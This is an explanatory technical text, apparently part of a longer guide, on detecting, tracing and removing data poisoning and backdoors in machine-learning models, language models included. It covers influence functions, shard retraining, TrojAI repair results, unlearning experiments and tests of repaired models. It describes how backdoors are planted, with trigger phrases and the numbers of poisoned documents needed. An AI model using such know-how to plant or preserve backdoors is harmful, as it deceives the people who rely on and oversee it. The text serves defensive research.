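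The tool also can't distinguish false disputes from honest ones that taught the model the same thing, so the firm would still need separate evidence before accusing anyone. Some mistakes aren't caused by poisoned data. Shan and colleagues note that the model may be inaccurate, or someone may have designed the input to fool it.

Finally, the tool traces only the attack that caused the mistake it starts from. If a second attacker has planted a backdoor in the same model, that backdoor stays hidden until somebody notices one of its effects.

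If several banks trained a fraud model together without sharing their data, nobody could run these steps on the full dataset. *UTrace* (2024) covers tracing poisoned data in private collaborative training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to identify the malicious participants instead of the individual examples.

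### Estimating the influence of each example

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. The obvious way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Repeating this for each of the payments firm's 12 million rows would take about 228 years at ten minutes per training run.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in the model's answer ≈ (1/n) × a × H⁻¹ × g

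Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g describes how the removed example pushed on the model's weights, and a describes how the answer changes when the weights change. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists changes to the weights.

Suppose a simple model has one weight, its estimate of a shop's dispute rate. It was trained on 100 payments, 11 of them disputed, so the estimate is 11%. If the model's error is half the squared difference between the estimate and the actual outcome, a and H are both 1. A disputed payment counts as 1, so its g is 0.11 − 1, or −0.89. Removing that payment should therefore change the estimate by −0.89/100, to 10.11%. The exact answer is 10/99, or 10.10%.

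The formula is less accurate for groups. If ten of the 11 disputes are false, adding up ten separate estimates gives a corrected rate of 2.1%, but the exact rate is one out of 90, or 1.1%. The estimated rate is too high because each separate estimate is calculated as if the other nine false disputes were still in the data.

Poisoned examples affect a model as a group, and Shan and colleagues think this is why influence functions, which estimate the effect of one example at a time, did badly in their tests. On the simple CIFAR-10 backdoor, influence functions had precision and recall below 69%, while the researchers' own tool reached about 99%.

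Influence functions also take a lot of computation. H has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 10 million weights has an H with 100 trillion entries. Practical versions have to approximate it. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. These tests are from 2022 and used image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about newer approximations or large language models.

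A rough influence score could still help the payments firm decide which disputes to investigate first, but it wouldn't help the insurer, which has none of the data originally used to train its language model.

### Retraining without the poison

If a company knows every poisoned example, it can remove the poison's effect completely by deleting those examples and training a new model from scratch. The payments firm can do this as part of its usual Monday work, using a corrected table, but the maker of a large language model might have to repeat months of training.

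A company will rarely find every poisoned example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when it finds only some. They poisoned some image datasets with a backdoor, in which a small white pattern made the model choose a particular class. They poisoned others with label confusion, swapping the labels on half of the pictures in two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned examples.

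Retraining failed to remove the backdoor even when poisoned examples made up only 1% of the training data and the researchers had identified 80% of them. On CIFAR-10, that leaves 100 of the 500 poisoned images in the training data, and a model can learn the backdoor again from those. The team saw similar trends when it poisoned only 0.2% of the data.

Language models could have the same problem. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents in the training data and the developers found 1,000 of them, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

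The company should therefore look for more poisoned data before it retrains the model, using the confirmed examples as a guide, as SAGE does with pictures. But Goel and colleagues point out that finding the rest may be impossible if there are few confirmed examples, each has many features, and the attacker has hidden the changes well.

### Retraining only part of a model

A company can retrain with less computation if it divides its training data in advance into separate parts, called shards, and trains a small model on each. The models vote on every new input. To remove a bad example, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Bourtoule and colleagues published a well-known version of this idea in 2021.

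How much retraining this avoids depends on how many shards contain poisoned data. If the payments firm divided its 12 million rows at random into 20 shards, the 24 false disputes would probably land in about 14 of them, and the firm would have to retrain those 14 models. If it assigned rows by merchant instead, all 24 would be in one shard, and the firm would have to retrain only one model. The attack would also be weaker from the start, because only one of the 20 votes would come from a poisoned model.

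Even if nobody attacks, each small model trained on one shard might well miss more fraud, because it would learn from only about 600 of the roughly 12,000 frauds in the firm's 12 weeks of data.

Sharding also doesn't help with poison the firm hasn't found. Goel and colleagues count Bourtoule's method among those that depend entirely on the remaining data, so any poison still in that data keeps its effect.

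### Fine-tuning, pruning and the TrojAI results

The insurer can't use either kind of retraining because it doesn't have the original data. It could fine-tune the model on clean examples and hope the backdoor fades. Or it could prune the model, removing neurons or weights that seem to serve only the backdoor.

TrojAI added repair to its contests in a second phase that began in 2022. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

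fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ attack success rate before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, fidelity is only the second number, the fraction of accuracy kept. A tool therefore scores lower if it damages such a model, which matters to a buyer who only suspects a backdoor.

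These are the results for three defences on classifiers of street signs, about half of which had backdoors.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

After simple pruning, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Pruning also made clean models wrong on about half of their inputs, so a company that wasn't sure its model had a backdoor would be better off not pruning it.

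The other two defences are versions of one team's method, which leaves the weights unchanged. A second network compares the first network's activations for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures. Depending on the version, it can then reject the picture or correct the activations so that the first network gives the right answer. The correcting version did very well, with a fidelity of 0.94 according to the text of the TrojAI report and 0.97 according to its table.

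The team trained the second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. The insurer would need a similar collection of language models. The reference pictures also have to be suitable. In a separate test, using pictures from a different source raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%, and including five poisoned pictures among the 300 raised it to 26%.

Other TrojAI teams changed the model itself without needing to know the trigger:

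- SEAM first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. It then teaches the model its proper task again with a small set of correct labels.
- ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the other layers on a few clean examples.
- MergeGuard merges some of the layers, which removes neurons associated with the backdoor and makes the model smaller. It is up to 17.7 times faster than other methods.
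- Tele-LoRA is for language models. A small network looks at the model's activations on harmless sentences and predicts a correction to its weights. The experiments that Reese and colleagues describe tested it on jailbreaks, so they don't show how well it removes a backdoor.

In the programme's report, Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but a defender "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". Most rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can learn to get around. The report recommends more work on certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee.

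A simpler option for the insurer is to download a different model. It would have to fine-tune the replacement on its letters again, but that is probably cheaper than repairing a model whose makers it no longer trusts.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen training examples had never been used. Researchers developed it largely for privacy law, so that a company could honour a customer's deletion request without retraining the model. If it worked, it would also be an attractive way to remove the effect of poisoned data.

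Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. They ran the tests on GPT-2, a small language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive, and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

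None of the eight methods worked against every type of attack. The clearest figures are for indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers the image classifier's accuracy on all inputs. The table shows its accuracy after repair with the full 10% budget.

| Repair | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
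| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training the last layers only | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Retrain the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The simplest method did best. Both methods that changed only the last layers made the poisoned classifier less accurate, and some of the other methods left it no more accurate than guessing. SCRUB, which trains a new model to copy the old one except on the poisoned examples, recovered up to three-quarters of the lost accuracy. But according to the paper's text, SCRUB completely failed against this attack, which doesn't match the table.

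Full retraining may even have beaten every unlearning method given the same amount of computation. The paper lists an accuracy of 87.0% for retraining beside two passes through the data and 89.2% beside ten, which would support this if the models were retrained for only that many passes.

Attacks with a specific target were harder to undo. Further training on clean data usually left them working, although the classifier's overall accuracy was good. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned examples, weakened the targeted attack on the image classifier but didn't help much with GPT-2. No method fully removed the backdoor from the film-review model, which was triggered by a word such as "Disney".

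Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. Poison also seems to move the weights in a direction in which training on clean data hardly moves them. If the attacker has pushed the weights east and clean data moves them only north or south, more clean data won't bring them back.

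Later work hasn't overturned this result. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for language models, treats poisoning as an especially informative test because it checks whether the model's behaviour has changed, not just whether it has stopped repeating certain text. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that an unlearned model can differ detectably from a retrained one even when all the training data was clean.

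Attackers can also slow down unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially designed data and then ask the company to delete it. Some unlearning methods take longer to remove this data, so the company loses much of the time it hoped to save.

The payments firm has little reason to take these risks, since it already retrains every week. Unlearning makes most sense for a company that has the training data but can't afford to retrain.

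### Unlearning with only some of the poison

Most unlearning methods approximate retraining, so they also work poorly when some of the poisoned examples haven't been found. Goel and colleagues found one partial exception, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. If all the poisoned examples rely on the same few weights, shrinking those weights can disable the backdoor even if some examples remain unknown.

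SSD removed the white-pattern backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned pictures. But it noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on other pictures and failed completely against label confusion. That failure matters to the payments firm because false disputes swap labels between "genuine" and "fraud" without adding a pattern that the model could store separately.

The tests also assumed that the known examples were a random sample of the poison. The firm's examples wouldn't be random, because the firm would find the accounts that share a device and miss those that an attacker had kept separate. A repair based on the accounts it found might not affect what the model learned from the ones it missed.

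Newer methods deal with parts of the problem:

- Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, adapted SSD so that unusual examples distort it less. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.68% to 1.41%.
- *SAP* is for wrong labels. It uses the model's own errors to choose a small set of examples to trust, then adjusts the weights to fit them. This could go wrong if the model has learned the false labels well, because they might then look trustworthy.
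- Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, studied models that learn from networks of linked items. Bad data is harder to contain there because its effects spread along the links. A fraud model that connects accounts through shared cards and devices would have this problem.

### How can a team test a repaired model?

The team has to check that the model still does its job and that the attack no longer works. The first check needs only ordinary test data. The second depends on what the team knows about the attack.

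The payments firm knows which shop the rival attacked. It can run the repaired model on that shop's past payments and compare the share of honest payments it blocks with the share at similar shops. If the model blocks 3% there and 0.1% at the others, the repair isn't finished.

A team that knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate directly. If it tries the trigger on 300 varied inputs and the attack never succeeds, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate for inputs like these is below 1%. It should also test variations of the trigger, because a repaired model may have learned to ignore only the exact phrase. If the insurer has repaired a model that approved claims containing "my solicitor", it should test "our solicitor" and "my lawyer" too.

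Without the trigger, the team can't calculate the attack success rate or the fidelity of the repair. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can't replace these measures, because it can be high even when the backdoor is intact.

The team can scan the model again with trigger inversion, but the scanner may miss a backdoor that the repair has only weakened.

Another common test checks whether the model still shows signs of having been trained on the deleted examples, usually by looking for suspiciously low error on them. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most unlearning methods passed this test even though the deleted data still influenced the model.

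They propose a stricter test, which a company has to prepare before training:

1. Add faint random noise to some of the training examples and keep a copy of the noise.
2. Train the model, then use the unlearning method to remove those examples.
3. For each one, calculate how small changes to the original, noise-free example would affect the model's error, and compare the pattern with the saved noise.

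If the model has forgotten the examples, the two patterns should match no better than chance. The test needs only one training run, whereas other sensitive tests can need hundreds. It can show that an unlearning method doesn't work, but a method that passes may still leave a particular backdoor in place.

A team can also test its repair method on backdoors it has planted itself. It could put a different one in each of 20 copies of the model, repair the copies and try the triggers. If all 20 backdoors stop working, the team can be about 95% confident that the method removes at least 86% of backdoors of that kind, but it still doesn't know whether the attacker's backdoor is of that kind.

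The payments firm's remaining option is to monitor the repaired model in use. Investigators could check a random sample of the payments the model approves, including those it rates safest. But if an attacker sends 200 fraudulent payments containing the trigger among a million payments in a week, a sample of 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them.
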